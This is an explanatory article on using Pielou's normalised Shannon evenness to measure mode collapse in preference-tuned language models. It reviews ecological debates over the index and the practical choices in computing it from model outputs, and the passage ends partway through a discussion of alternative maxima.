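# Normalised Shannon evenness as a measure of lost output diversity in preference-tuned language models

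## What do evenness and mode collapse mean for a language model?

Normalised Shannon evenness is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly observations are spread across categories. Ecologists call it Pielou's J, after E. C. Pielou, and apply it to counts of animals or plants sorted by species. It equals 1 when every species is equally common and comes close to 0 when nearly all the animals or plants belong to one species. Many researchers have found that language models give less varied answers after developers train them on human preferences. This loss is usually called "mode collapse", and J is one candidate for measuring it, since it can be calculated for a model's answers in the same way as for species.

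### From a prompt to a table of counts

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a response, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a given prompt, and each response is one draw from it. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw, and a temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged.

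The full distribution of a model's answers to an interesting prompt is too large to write out, but we can sample from it by asking the same question many times, each in a fresh conversation, then sorting the answers into categories and counting them. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) did this with 105 models and 96 prompts like "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", putting each prompt to each model eight times at a requested temperature of 1.0. One-word answers are easy to sort because two answers either match or don't. For the prompt "Pick a word", the models together produced 816 answers: "serendipity" 372 times, "apple" 44, "ephemeral" 30, "hello" 25, "lantern" 24, and 117 other words for the remaining 321. With longer responses, somebody has to decide what counts as the same answer, and the counts depend on that decision.

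### How training shapes the distribution

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage changes the model's output probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. This produces a base model, whose distribution roughly follows that of the text. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

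The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue training the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. According to *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), the model learns from these pairs to follow instructions and to structure its answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human preferences instead of examples to copy. People compare two or more responses to a prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher predicted scores. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, typically the version produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

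Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of data, pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, but without reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, again keeping it close to the reference copy. "Preference tuning" covers both methods. Some developers add a further round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to a sum. The open model families Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, which Fortier and her co-authors studied, were trained with SFT, then DPO, then this last step.

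Comparing a finished model with its base model measures the combined effect of all training stages on diversity, while comparing it with the SFT version measures only the effect of the stages after SFT. The two comparisons can give different results, because much of the narrowing may already have happened by the end of SFT.

### Entropy, evenness and the effective number

The simplest summary of a table of counts is its richness, the number of different categories in it. For "Pick a word" the richness is 122. Richness gives a word that turned up once the same weight as "serendipity", which is a serious weakness when the concern is that one answer dominates. Jost (2019) points out in *What do we mean by diversity?* that a butterfly community with ten species, nine of them extremely rare, is more like a community with one species than one with ten equally common species.

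Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If n categories have shares p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that add up to 1, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a category with a share of zero adds nothing. The quantity −ln p can be read as the surprise of an answer with share p. It is 0 for an answer that always comes and about 4.6 for one that comes once in a hundred draws. H is the average surprise per draw, so a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0.

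For a given n, entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. If two categories have unequal shares, p and a smaller q, moving a tiny share ε from the larger to the smaller changes the entropy by about ε ln(p/q), which is positive because p exceeds q. Any table with unequal shares can therefore be changed to increase its entropy, so the maximum occurs only when every share is 1/n. Each category then contributes (1/n) ln n, for a total of ln n.

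J divides the entropy by this ceiling:

J = H / ln n

for n of at least 2, since ln 1 is 0. PRIMER-e's *Univariate measures*, a manual page for ecologists, gives the same formula with the number of species observed as n. An analyst of model outputs could instead use the length of a list drawn up beforehand, and the choice can change the score a great deal.

Many papers compute entropy with base-2 logarithms, which give a result in bits; natural logarithms give nats. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats the base as a choice of unit, because changing it multiplies every logarithm by the same constant. That constant rescales the entropy H. The evenness J is the same in any base, because the constant appears in both its numerator and its denominator and cancels.

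Four answers with different shares show how the quantities behave. The richness is 4 in every row.

| Shares of the four answers | H (nats) | H (bits) | J | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 1.386 | 2.000 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10% | 1.280 | 1.846 | 0.92 | 3.60 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10% | 0.940 | 1.357 | 0.68 | 2.56 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1% | 0.168 | 0.242 | 0.12 | 1.18 |

In the bottom row, the dominant answer contributes 0.97 × 0.030, or about 0.030 nats, and each of the three rare answers contributes 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.046 nats. The total is 0.168 nats, and dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives J = 0.12. The rare answers contribute most of the remaining entropy. J can be close to 1 even when the distribution is clearly uneven. In the second row it is 0.92, although the most common answer is four times as frequent as the rarest.

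The last column, exp(H), is the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. In Jost's example, a community with an entropy of 2.77 nats corresponds to 16 equally common species, and one with 3.46 nats corresponds to 32. The second community has twice the variety but only a quarter more entropy, which is why Jost prefers the effective number for comparisons.

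J and exp(H) measure different things. J is 1 whether there are two equally common answers or two hundred, while exp(H) is 2 in the first case and 200 in the second. Parikh's table for "Pick a word" shows how much the measures can differ on real data. Richness is 122, but exp(H) is less than about 22, and J with n = 122 is less than about 0.64. Those would be the values if the 117 less common words had divided their 321 answers equally, the arrangement with the most entropy.

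### Where "mode collapse" comes from

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, a kind of output that is more likely than those around it. The phrase "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for generating images and other data that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. A second, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. The 2014 paper already warned of a failure it called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output, so its outputs are not diverse enough to match the data.

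Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats this as another name for mode collapse. It reports that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common, as when a generator produces many pictures of one dog from different angles. It also shows a toy case in which the real data form several separate clusters and the generator produces only one cluster at a time, switching to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that mode collapse gets its name because the data have many modes and the generator covers only some of them.

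Parikh credits the pseudonymous writer Janus with the earliest account of mode collapse in models trained with RLHF. The term is now routine, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned and RLHF-trained language models across political opinion, creative writing and coding. In a GAN, mode collapse means failing to cover part of a definite target, the distribution of the training images. There is no agreed target for how a preference-tuned model should answer when someone asks it to name a tree, and the term has come to cover several different kinds of loss.

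### What the term covers now

Mode collapse most often means that one answer, or a handful, crowds out the rest. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a model that has converged on a low-entropy distribution over a small region of possible outputs that scores well on the reward. How large a share counts as dominant depends on the question. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 10,000 random character descriptions, and more than 10% of the characters had the first name Astrid. That share would be unremarkable for one of four possible answers, but it is very high for one first name among thousands.

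Other authors focus on the loss of rare answers. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a trained model that concentrates on the dominant patterns of the real world and underrepresents those already in the minority, such as male nurses and same-sex couples. Fairness researchers call the extreme form of this "erasure". In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) surveys the vocabulary and places this term alongside mode collapse. Rare answers can vanish while the common ones stay well balanced, so this loss can occur without a single dominant answer.

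Responses can also be similar in wording or content, which matters most for longer responses. Fortier and her co-authors drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended questions, used a separate model to convert each response into a vector of numbers, and measured how close together the vectors lay. Responses to the same question often read as paraphrases of each other. Dhingra cites work by Xu and colleagues in which stories with different wording kept reusing the same plot elements. In both cases, a count of distinct texts would be high despite the similarity.

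Evenness and mode collapse can also describe agreement between models. In Parikh's census, "oak" made up 95% of the trees named by the 105 models, and in 28 of the 96 categories one answer made up at least 80% of the pool. This agreement is separate from variety within a model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese in all eight of its runs, while the other models favour cheddar. A J score computed only on those eight answers could not reveal that its repeated answer differed from the consensus.

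Some uses stretch the term further. *Distributional Alignment* applies "mode collapse" to Santurkar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models lean left in their political opinions. But a model's answers could shift left and stay as spread out as before.

A narrow distribution is sometimes desirable. Dhingra gives the example of asking for the capital of France, where any variety in the answer is an error. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to avoid toxic language wants all its outputs to avoid it. A low J on one prompt therefore does not establish a loss of diversity without a comparison to an earlier stage of the same model, a list of answers that ought to appear, or human answers. Parikh compared models with people on 20 categories that had published data on human answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them.

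Inspecting responses one at a time will not reveal a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* points out that a collapsed model's outputs score well on the measures used in training, and that the reward keeps rising while variety falls. Lanchantin and co-authors add that a model could do well on accuracy or on win rate (how often judges prefer its response to another model's) while giving the same response to a prompt every time. Only a measure computed over many responses can detect the loss, and J is about the simplest to compute, since it needs only a table of counts. The question is whether J, a single number between 0 and 1, falls when tuning removes answers that ought to be there and holds steady when it does not.

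## How have ecologists and geographers used the index, and what do they dispute about it?

Ecologists have argued since the 1960s about whether J measures evenness and nothing else, and many of their objections carry over to language models.

### Separating evenness from richness

Shannon introduced the ratio in 1948, before ecologists adopted it. He divided the entropy of a source by its maximum, called the result relative entropy, and called one minus that ratio redundancy. Ecologists who borrowed Shannon entropy as a measure of species diversity found that it rises when new species arrive or when the species already present become more equal in number. In 1964 M. Lloyd and R. J. Ghelardi tried to measure this equality by itself, under the name "equitability". To do so, they needed to define which set of species shares would count as fully equitable.

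Lloyd and Ghelardi used Robert MacArthur's "broken stick" model as their standard instead of equal shares. Hurlbert, in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), reports their reasoning that numerical equality among species is too much to expect. In the model, a stick is broken at random points, and the length of each piece is the share of one species. With four species, the pieces average 52, 27, 15 and 6% of the stick, from longest to shortest. A community with those shares is fully equitable by Lloyd and Ghelardi's standard, but its J is only 0.83.

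E. C. Pielou, then at the statistical research service of Canada's Department of Agriculture, divided H by ln S, the value it would have if all S observed species had equal shares. Later authors credit the index to one of two papers she published in the same journal in 1966, *The measurement of diversity in different types of biological collections* or *Species-diversity and pattern-diversity in the study of ecological succession*. Hurlbert also preferred equal shares as the standard, because he thought the broken stick put the results in somewhat arbitrary units.

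He was less happy with the entropy itself because, he wrote, nobody had specified what the number of bits per individual means for the animals and plants in a community. This objection is weaker for language models, since Shannon devised entropy to measure the information in messages.

Hurlbert also objected to the bottom of the scale. J compares the observed entropy with the highest value possible for S species, but it takes zero as the lowest. A collection that contains several species cannot have zero entropy, because each of them must have at least one member. His example is a pair of collections with 20 individuals each, one with counts of 17, 1, 1, 1 and the other with counts of 15, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Both are as uneven as their number of species allows, yet J is 0.42 for the collection of four species and 0.54 for the collection of six. Hurlbert preferred a version that gives both of them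 a score of 0:

V = (H − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)

Small samples of model outputs also impose a minimum on J. If a model gives two different answers in eight runs, J cannot be lower than 0.54, its value when one answer appears seven times and the other once.

Ecologists went on to use the index widely, and not only for counts of species in a habitat. Hurlbert mentions that Kohn, who studied cone snails on atoll reefs, used 1 − J to measure how far a species specialises in particular foods. Chisholm (2026) describes two more recent uses in *The Usefulness of Evenness*. One team used J in a meta-analysis of 54 forest studies and found that it predicted productivity better than richness did. Another used it to study pest control on farms. Chisholm warns that J tends to rise with the number of species, so researchers comparing plots of different richness may mistake an effect of richness for an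 effect of evenness.

### Hill numbers

By 1971 there were so many indices of diversity that Hurlbert proposed abandoning the term. Two years later M. O. Hill showed that several of the indices belong to one family. For shares pᵢ and an order q, the Hill number is

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum runs over all the species present. At q = 0 every share contributes 1, so D(0) is the richness S. At q = 2 the formula gives 1 / Σ pᵢ², the inverse Simpson index. As q grows without limit, D(q) approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common species. A higher order therefore gives common species more weight.

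The formula is undefined at q = 1, where its exponent would require division by zero, so D(1) means the limit of D(q) as q approaches 1. The logarithm of D(q) is ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q), whose numerator and denominator both go to zero at q = 1. Their derivatives there are Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and −1, so by L'Hôpital's rule the logarithm tends to −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is H. D(1) is therefore exp(H), the effective number of categories.

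Two invented communities show why the order matters.

| Community | D(0) | D(1) | D(2) | D(∞) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six equally common species | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| One species with 50%, fifty with 1% each | 51 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The community with the dominant species is more diverse at orders 0 and 1 and less diverse at order 2. Both rankings are valid, and the choice of order depends on whether someone cares more about the fifty rare species, which favours a low order, or about the dominant one, which favours a high order.

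Hill numbers also double when an ecologist pools two communities of equal size that have the same set of shares but no species in common. Each share halves and appears twice, so Σ pᵢ^q is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)^q = 2^(1 − q). Raising that factor to the power 1/(1 − q) gives 2. The ratio of any two Hill numbers therefore stays the same, and Hill proposed such ratios as measures of evenness.

Some of these ratios give misleading results. Kvålseth (2015), in *Evenness indices once again*, tested a popular variant, (D(2) − 1) / (D(1) − 1), on two sets of three shares. It gives 0.58 for shares of 80, 10 and 10%, and 0.67 for shares of 80, 19 and 1%, although the first set is more even. The ratio exp(H)/S, which is D(1) divided by D(0), does not have this defect and became the main rival to J.

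Hill numbers have since gained wide support among ecologists, according to Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*. They found no such agreement in research on language technology, where 188 papers used about 80 diversity measures under more than 100 names. Hardly any of those measures dealt with evenness alone.

### Land uses, landscape patches and landmarks

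Transport and public-health researchers use Pielou's formula, which they call land-use mix or the entropy index, often to test whether people walk more in mixed neighbourhoods. The categories are uses such as housing, shops, offices and parks, and the shares are proportions of land or floor area. Researchers differ in how they set the maximum. Some take the logarithm of the number of uses on a standard list, and others count only the uses present in the neighbourhood. A district split equally between housing and warehouses scores 1 if the researcher counts only the uses present, and ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 with a standard list of six uses.

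Critics of the index point out that equal areas are an odd ideal, since a few shops can serve many homes. The formula also treats all uses as interchangeable, so housing mixed with warehouses scores the same as housing mixed with shops, although only the shops give residents somewhere to walk to. The score does not depend on location, so a district with all its shops at one end scores the same as one with a shop on every corner.

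Landscape ecologists apply the formula to maps and call it Shannon's evenness index. Their categories are patch types such as forest, wetland and cropland, and each share is the proportion of the mapped area that a type covers. FRAGSTATS, a widely used program for such work, sets the maximum to the logarithm of the number of patch types present. Here too, the score does not depend on arrangement, so a map that is half forest and half cropland scores 1 whether the forest is a single block or a hundred fragments. Pielou used a separate term, "pattern-diversity", which is high when individuals of different species are so thoroughly mixed that any small area usually contains several species.

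Geographers have recently begun studying the outputs of AI models. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) gave OpenAI image models the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" in 30 separate sessions per model. The newest model dated from December 2025. The researchers recorded the landmark in the foreground of each image and used these landmarks as the categories. GPT Image 1 put St. Stephen's Cathedral in the foreground of 97% of its images, and the only other landmark it produced was Karlskirche, a baroque church.

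The study used Hill numbers rather than J, so it did not divide by a maximum. For comparison, 29 images of the cathedral and one of the Karlskirche give an effective number of 1.16 and an observed-category J of 0.21. GPT Image 1 had the lowest diversity at every order. DALL·E 2, the oldest model in the set, had the highest at orders above about 1, although a third of its images contained no landmark the researchers could identify.

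Liu and colleagues then raised the same objection that critics make to land-use mix. A set of images divided between two churches is less varied than one divided between a church and an opera house, but Hill numbers do not reflect the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore added the Leinster–Cobbold number, which accounts for similarity between categories. Each term in the Hill formula is pᵢ multiplied by pᵢ^(q − 1). The Leinster–Cobbold number replaces the second pᵢ with the sum of all the shares, each weighted by its category's similarity to category i, so a category counts as common if similar categories are common.

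The researchers calculated the similarity of two landmarks as 1 / (1 + links), counting the links between them in Wikidata, an open database of concepts. The cathedral and Karlskirche are three links apart, so their similarity is 0.25. Each is four links from the Vienna State Opera, a similarity of 0.20. At order 2, the two churches, if equally common, count as 1 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1.6 landmarks instead of 2.

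When similarity was included, GPT Image 1.5, the newest model, replaced DALL·E 2 as the most diverse at orders above about 1.5. The largest diversity value in the study also fell, from 6 to less than 3.5. Liu and colleagues read that drop as evidence that the models are much less diverse than Hill numbers indicate. But part of the drop comes from the similarity scale, on which no two landmarks in the study score below 0.20. Even six equally common landmarks with that minimum similarity would have a diversity of only 3.

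### Four axioms

With so many indices to choose from, some ecologists tried to agree first on how any evenness index should behave. They borrowed their requirements from economists who study inequality of income. Chisholm lists four axioms, here in terms of species:

- Symmetry: the order in which an ecologist lists the species makes no difference.
- Scale invariance: only relative abundances matter, so counting in dozens instead of ones changes nothing.
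- Transfer: moving abundance from a commoner species to a rarer one raises the index. Economists know this as the Robin Hood principle.
- Replication invariance: if every species gains the same number of "copies" with the same abundance, the index stays the same.

An index that satisfies all four axioms is "Lorenz-consistent", after the curve that economists use to show how much of a country's income goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. Two Lorenz-consistent indices may still rank communities differently if the communities' Lorenz curves cross. Chisholm gives the example of one community with counts of 1, 1, 10 and another with counts of 1, 10, 10.

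J satisfies the first three axioms. It is a sum over shares, so neither order nor units matter, and entropy rises with any transfer from a more common species to a rarer one. But J fails replication invariance. In a community of two species with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, J rises if each species is replaced with ten or a hundred equally common ones.

| Copies of the community | Species | H (nats) | J | exp(H)/S |
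|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.325 | 0.469 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.628 | 0.877 | 0.692 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.930 | 0.931 | 0.692 |

In every row, half of the species hold 90% of the individuals. Making k copies of the community adds ln k to both the entropy and its maximum, so J becomes (H + ln k) / (ln S + ln k). As k grows, the ln k terms dominate and J approaches 1, however uneven the original community was. exp(H)/S does not change, because exp(H) and S both grow k-fold.

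However, J can range from 0 to 1 at any richness, whereas exp(H)/S cannot fall below 1/S. Jost compares the two indices in a table in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, using communities of 4 to 512 species. When one species makes up practically the whole community, J is 0 at every richness, while exp(H)/S falls from 0.25 to 0.002 as species are added. When the effective number of species is half the richness, exp(H)/S stays at 0.5, while J rises from 0.50 to 0.89.

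No index can have both properties. A two-species community in which one species has almost all the abundance could score close to an index's lowest value. Two copies of it make a four-species community in which two species share almost all the abundance, and replication invariance requires the same score. Shifting nearly all the abundance of one dominant species to the other must then lower the score under the transfer axiom, so the lowest value for four species must be below the lowest value for two.

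This conflict also bears on Lloyd, Ghelardi and Pielou's original aim. Jost (2010) argues in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* that no one can split diversity into independent components of richness and evenness. Even in the obvious split, where exp(H) is S multiplied by exp(H)/S, the richness S limits the evenness exp(H)/S, which cannot go below 0.5 with two species but can go as low as 0.01 with a hundred.

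Chisholm compares the indices by asking whether a community with counts of 1 and 1,000 should be exactly as even as one with counts of 1, 1, 1,000 and 1,000, or about as even as one with counts of 1, 1 and 1,000. J is 0.01 for the original community, 0.51 for the duplicated one and 0.01 for the one with an extra rare species. The corresponding values of exp(H)/S are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.34. Chisholm recommends exp(H)/S over J because he wants to keep replication invariance, which means that duplicating a community leaves its evenness unchanged. He accepts that the lowest possible value of exp(H)/S depends on richness, because he thinks a community with more species should be able to be more uneven.

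That answer is awkward for detecting collapse. If a question has two possible answers and a model gives one of them 999 times in 1,000, exp(H)/S is still about 0.50, which looks moderate but is almost the lowest value possible with two categories. J is 0.01. The two indices can rank distributions differently only when the number of categories differs. On a fixed list of categories, both rise and fall with H, so they put two training stages in the same order. The orders may differ if an analyst uses the number of categories observed instead, because tuning can make some answers disappear.

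### Is dependence on richness a fault?

Kvålseth thinks that ecologists have given replication too much weight. He argues that an index that runs from 0 to 1 has to depend on S, because it adjusts for richness by dividing by a maximum that depends on S. Statisticians who work with categorical data have long used an index built this way, the index of qualitative variation, and they do not seem much troubled by its dependence on the number of categories.

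Kvålseth also doubts that replication makes sense for categories. An economist can combine two groups of people with the same distribution of incomes and get a group twice as large. But if two neighbouring areas have the same types of apple tree in the same numbers, combining them doubles the count for each type and does not change the number of types. Dividing every category in two, for instance by separating males from females, does count as replication, but Kvålseth sees no reason why evenness should then stay the same. To him, shares of 40, 40, 10 and 10% are clearly more even than shares of 80 and 20%, because they differ less from each other.

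J is consistent with Kvålseth's view, at 0.86 against 0.72. With model outputs, however, the analyst decides how to divide the categories. Splitting every category into two equal halves raises J by 0.14 in this example, even though the model has not changed. Kvålseth's argument is stronger when the categories are given in advance, as species more or less are, than when two studies have sorted answers at different levels of detail.

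His own complaint about J is that its values are too high. He compares two sets of shares: 75 and 25%, and 60% with four shares of 10%. Each lies exactly halfway between complete evenness and complete dominance, measured as a straight-line distance between lists of shares, so he thinks that both should score 0.50. J gives 0.81 and 0.76. He then generated 25 sets of shares at random, with 2 to 30 categories, and found that J exceeded the distance-based score by as much as about 150%. The index he prefers is

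E = 1 − √((S Σ pᵢ² − 1) / (S − 1))

which measures how far the shares have moved from complete dominance towards equality, on a scale where halfway is 0.50.

J can also be inflated for a language model. Suppose that a model gives one stock answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly from twenty answers, including the stock one. Its J is 0.70, while Kvålseth's index is 0.50. If it gives the stock answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks evenly as before, J is still 0.35, while Kvålseth's index is 0.20. Kvålseth concludes that J can show that one distribution is more even than another, but not how much more even it is. A fall in J from 0.9 to 0.8 is not necessarily the same size of loss as one from 0.5 to 0.4.

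Chisholm replies that it is unclear why distance from perfect evenness should be treated as an axiom. Straight-line distance is a convention, and Kvålseth defends it mainly as the standard one, but his warning about differences does not depend on it. J, its square and its square root all rank distributions in the same order, and the four axioms give no reason to treat the gaps on one of those scales as more meaningful than the gaps on another.

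Kvålseth does accept one concern, that richness (S), and therefore J, depends on sample size when the counts come from a random sample and the total number of species is unknown. He advises ecologists to describe only the evenness of the sample then.

### Does evenness exist?

Alroy (2025), the harshest critic of the index, rejects the concept of evenness itself. In *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, he argues that evenness is an abstraction ecologists invented and that it provides almost no information about real communities. He tested J and other statistics on 3,095 inventories of trees and of animals from mammals to mosquitoes, each with a count for every species found.

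In one test, he deleted the most common species from each inventory, recomputed the statistics, and checked whether the inventories kept their ranking. This left 2,580 inventories to compare. In another, he redrew each list of species at random with replacement, so that some species appeared twice and others dropped out. He also paired each inventory with the one most similar to it in rare species and checked whether the two had similar scores. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

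| Statistic | Most common species removed | Species list redrawn | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.755 | 0.793 | 0.090 |
| exp(H) | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.630 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Richness, estimated from a log-normal model | 0.976 | 0.906 | 0.843 |

J did worst in every column. It also correlated weakly but clearly with richness (0.184), although Pielou designed it to remove the effect of richness. Alroy blames incomplete sampling. When surveyors miss species, ln S is too small and J comes out too high. He recommends that ecologists fit a mathematical model to the whole list of counts and report its parameters. J correlated only loosely with those parameters, at −0.752 for one model's measure of spread and −0.404 for another's.

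These results are less damaging than they look, because two of the tests remove or ignore what J measures. Randomly redrawing a species list leaves out the most common species about one time in three, which is much like deleting it on purpose. The pairing method largely ignores common species. Alroy's example of a good match pairs a community with counts of 1, 2 and 10 with one that has counts of 1, 2 and 1,000. Their J values are 0.63 and 0.02, and an evenness index that gave them similar scores would be useless.

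Chisholm similarly replies that surveyors sample individual animals and plants, not whole species, so an index should not be judged by how little it changes when a species is lost. In Chisholm's view, a useful index should react when a very abundant species is added or lost. Likewise, if a mode-collapsed model names an oak nine times in ten, the analyst wants a score that depends heavily on the oaks.

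Chisholm agrees that evenness indices might be unnecessary if one model fitted all communities, but ecologists have not found one. Until they do, he thinks a summary number should be judged by whether it helps research. In his simulation of four species competing for four resources, exp(H)/S explained 68% of the variation in total biomass over 100 runs, while the abundance of the most common species explained only 10%. The simulation shows that evenness can be informative but doesn't establish that it usually is, and Chisholm grants that the field evidence is not unanimous.

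He also concedes that high evenness is not always good. In the Mora forests of Trinidad, a single species makes up 85 to 95% of the canopy, and no conservationist would try to make it more even. Like Kvålseth, he is cautious about samples, which miss rare species and so usually overstate the evenness of the community. He therefore recommends treating a sample's evenness as a description of the sample alone. To compare communities, he would use samples of equal coverage, in which the observed species make up the same share of each community. Hurlbert had asked for samples of equal size. In 1971 he suspected that some of the differences in evenness his colleagues had published came only from differences in how many individuals they had counted.

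## How is the index computed from a model's outputs?

To compute the index, an analyst chooses prompts, fixes the sampling settings, collects N outputs for each prompt and sorts them into categories. The analyst then calculates the entropy H for each prompt from the share of outputs in each category, divides H by a maximum, and averages the results over the prompts. Every step involves a decision that can change the score, and the choice of maximum can turn a fall in the score into a rise.

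### From prompts to counts

The prompts need more than one acceptable answer, or a low score doesn't indicate lost diversity. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, used 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They put each request to four models 100 times at a temperature of 0.9 and counted how often each item came up.

When a model outputs lists, the analyst has to decide whether to count individual items or whole lists. If a model names the same ten actors in every run, counting actors gives ten equally common categories and an observed-category J of 1, even though the answer never changed, while counting whole lists gives one category and an entropy of 0. Agrawal and Goyal counted items, so their entropy cannot fall below log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, as long as no list repeats an item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.65 bits, not far above that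 minimum. Prompts that ask for one answer, like those in Parikh's census, avoid the problem.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sorts answers longer than a word by using a second model that estimates whether one text implies another. Two answers go into the same category if each implies the other with a probability above 0.5. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the analyst has to decide whether to count that text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) removes it, so its scores describe only the final answers.

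The analyst also has to decide how to count refusals. If a model used to answer "oak" every time and now refuses half the time, treating refusals as a category gives two equally common categories and perfect evenness. Excluding refusals avoids this, but the number of usable answers then differs between models and should be reported.

The index should be computed separately for each prompt and then averaged across prompts. If a model always names a dog on one prompt, an eagle on another, and a different fixed animal on each of three more, its entropy is 0 on every prompt, and so is the average. If the analyst instead pools an equal number of outputs from each prompt before computing entropy, the five animals are equally common and the entropy is ln 5. Pooled entropy is then the average entropy within prompts plus a term for how much the answers differ between prompts. That term is never negative,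 so pooling can hide a loss of diversity on individual prompts.

### Why both models need the same decoding settings

At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives two one-token answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 80% and 20%. J falls from 0.88 to 0.71 even though the model is the same.

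Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. In nucleus (top-p) sampling, a common form, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. An answer that begins with a rare enough token never appears, however many outputs the analyst collects.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the effects of temperature and truncation on one tuned model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, with ten answers to each of 200 questions. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 cut the average number of categories per question from 3.58 to 2.96 and the average entropy from 0.832 to 0.668. Truncation at 0.9, with the temperature left at 1.0, lowered the entropy less, to 0.786. An analyst who sampled a base model at temperature 1.0 and its tuned version at 0.7 would therefore attribute to training some diversity loss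 that the lower temperature caused.

Karouzos and his co-authors sampled 13 versions of OLMo 3 with the same settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95, even though the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. The supervised fine-tuning that turned the base model into a reasoning model removed 62% of its diversity, measured as the average distance between vector representations of its answers. The DPO stage that followed removed another 4% of the original diversity, and a mismatch in settings could obscure an effect that small.

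Parikh warns that not all providers of commercial models honour the temperature a user requests, so requesting the same temperature may not ensure that the models run at the same temperature. For each model, he reports the number of different answers divided by the number of samples, and treats this ratio as a rough gauge of the actual temperature. However, a low ratio could come from either a low temperature or a model that produces a narrow range of answers, and an analyst of mode collapse needs to distinguish the two.

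The requested output format also has to match. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) gave models 31 of the census prompts twice, asking once for a plain reply and once for JSON. Different models' answers were more similar to each other in JSON. This does not necessarily mean that each model's own answers became less varied, but it is enough reason not to compare one model's plain answers with another's JSON answers.

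A base model and a chat model cannot be matched completely, because developers train only the chat model to expect a template that marks the turns of a conversation. Karouzos and his co-authors cite earlier work by Yun and colleagues in which the template itself reduced diversity. Comparing two tuned stages that share a template, such as SFT and DPO, avoids this problem.

Identical sampling settings are appropriate for measuring how training changed a model. Measuring how varied users' answers are requires sampling each model with the settings its users get, so the result reflects both the model and the sampler.

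### Three maxima

Once the analyst has H for a prompt, there are three common choices of maximum.

Dividing the Shannon entropy by ln S, where S is the number of categories that appeared, gives observed-category J, the version ecologists use. It measures how evenly the sample is spread across the answers that appeared, and answers that never appeared do not affect it. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the words in human and model responses, with the observed vocabulary as the categories. The study also uses Simpson concentration, the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same. Human responses had the highest normalised entropy in both sentence-completion tasks, but their concentration was average rather than the lowest.

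Dividing by ln K, where K is the length of a list drawn up in advance, gives fixed-list J. It measures how close the answers come to an even spread over the whole list, so an answer that disappears lowers the score. The two versions are related by

H / ln K = (H / ln S) × (ln S / ln K)

which means that fixed-list J is observed-category J multiplied by a factor for how much of the list appeared.

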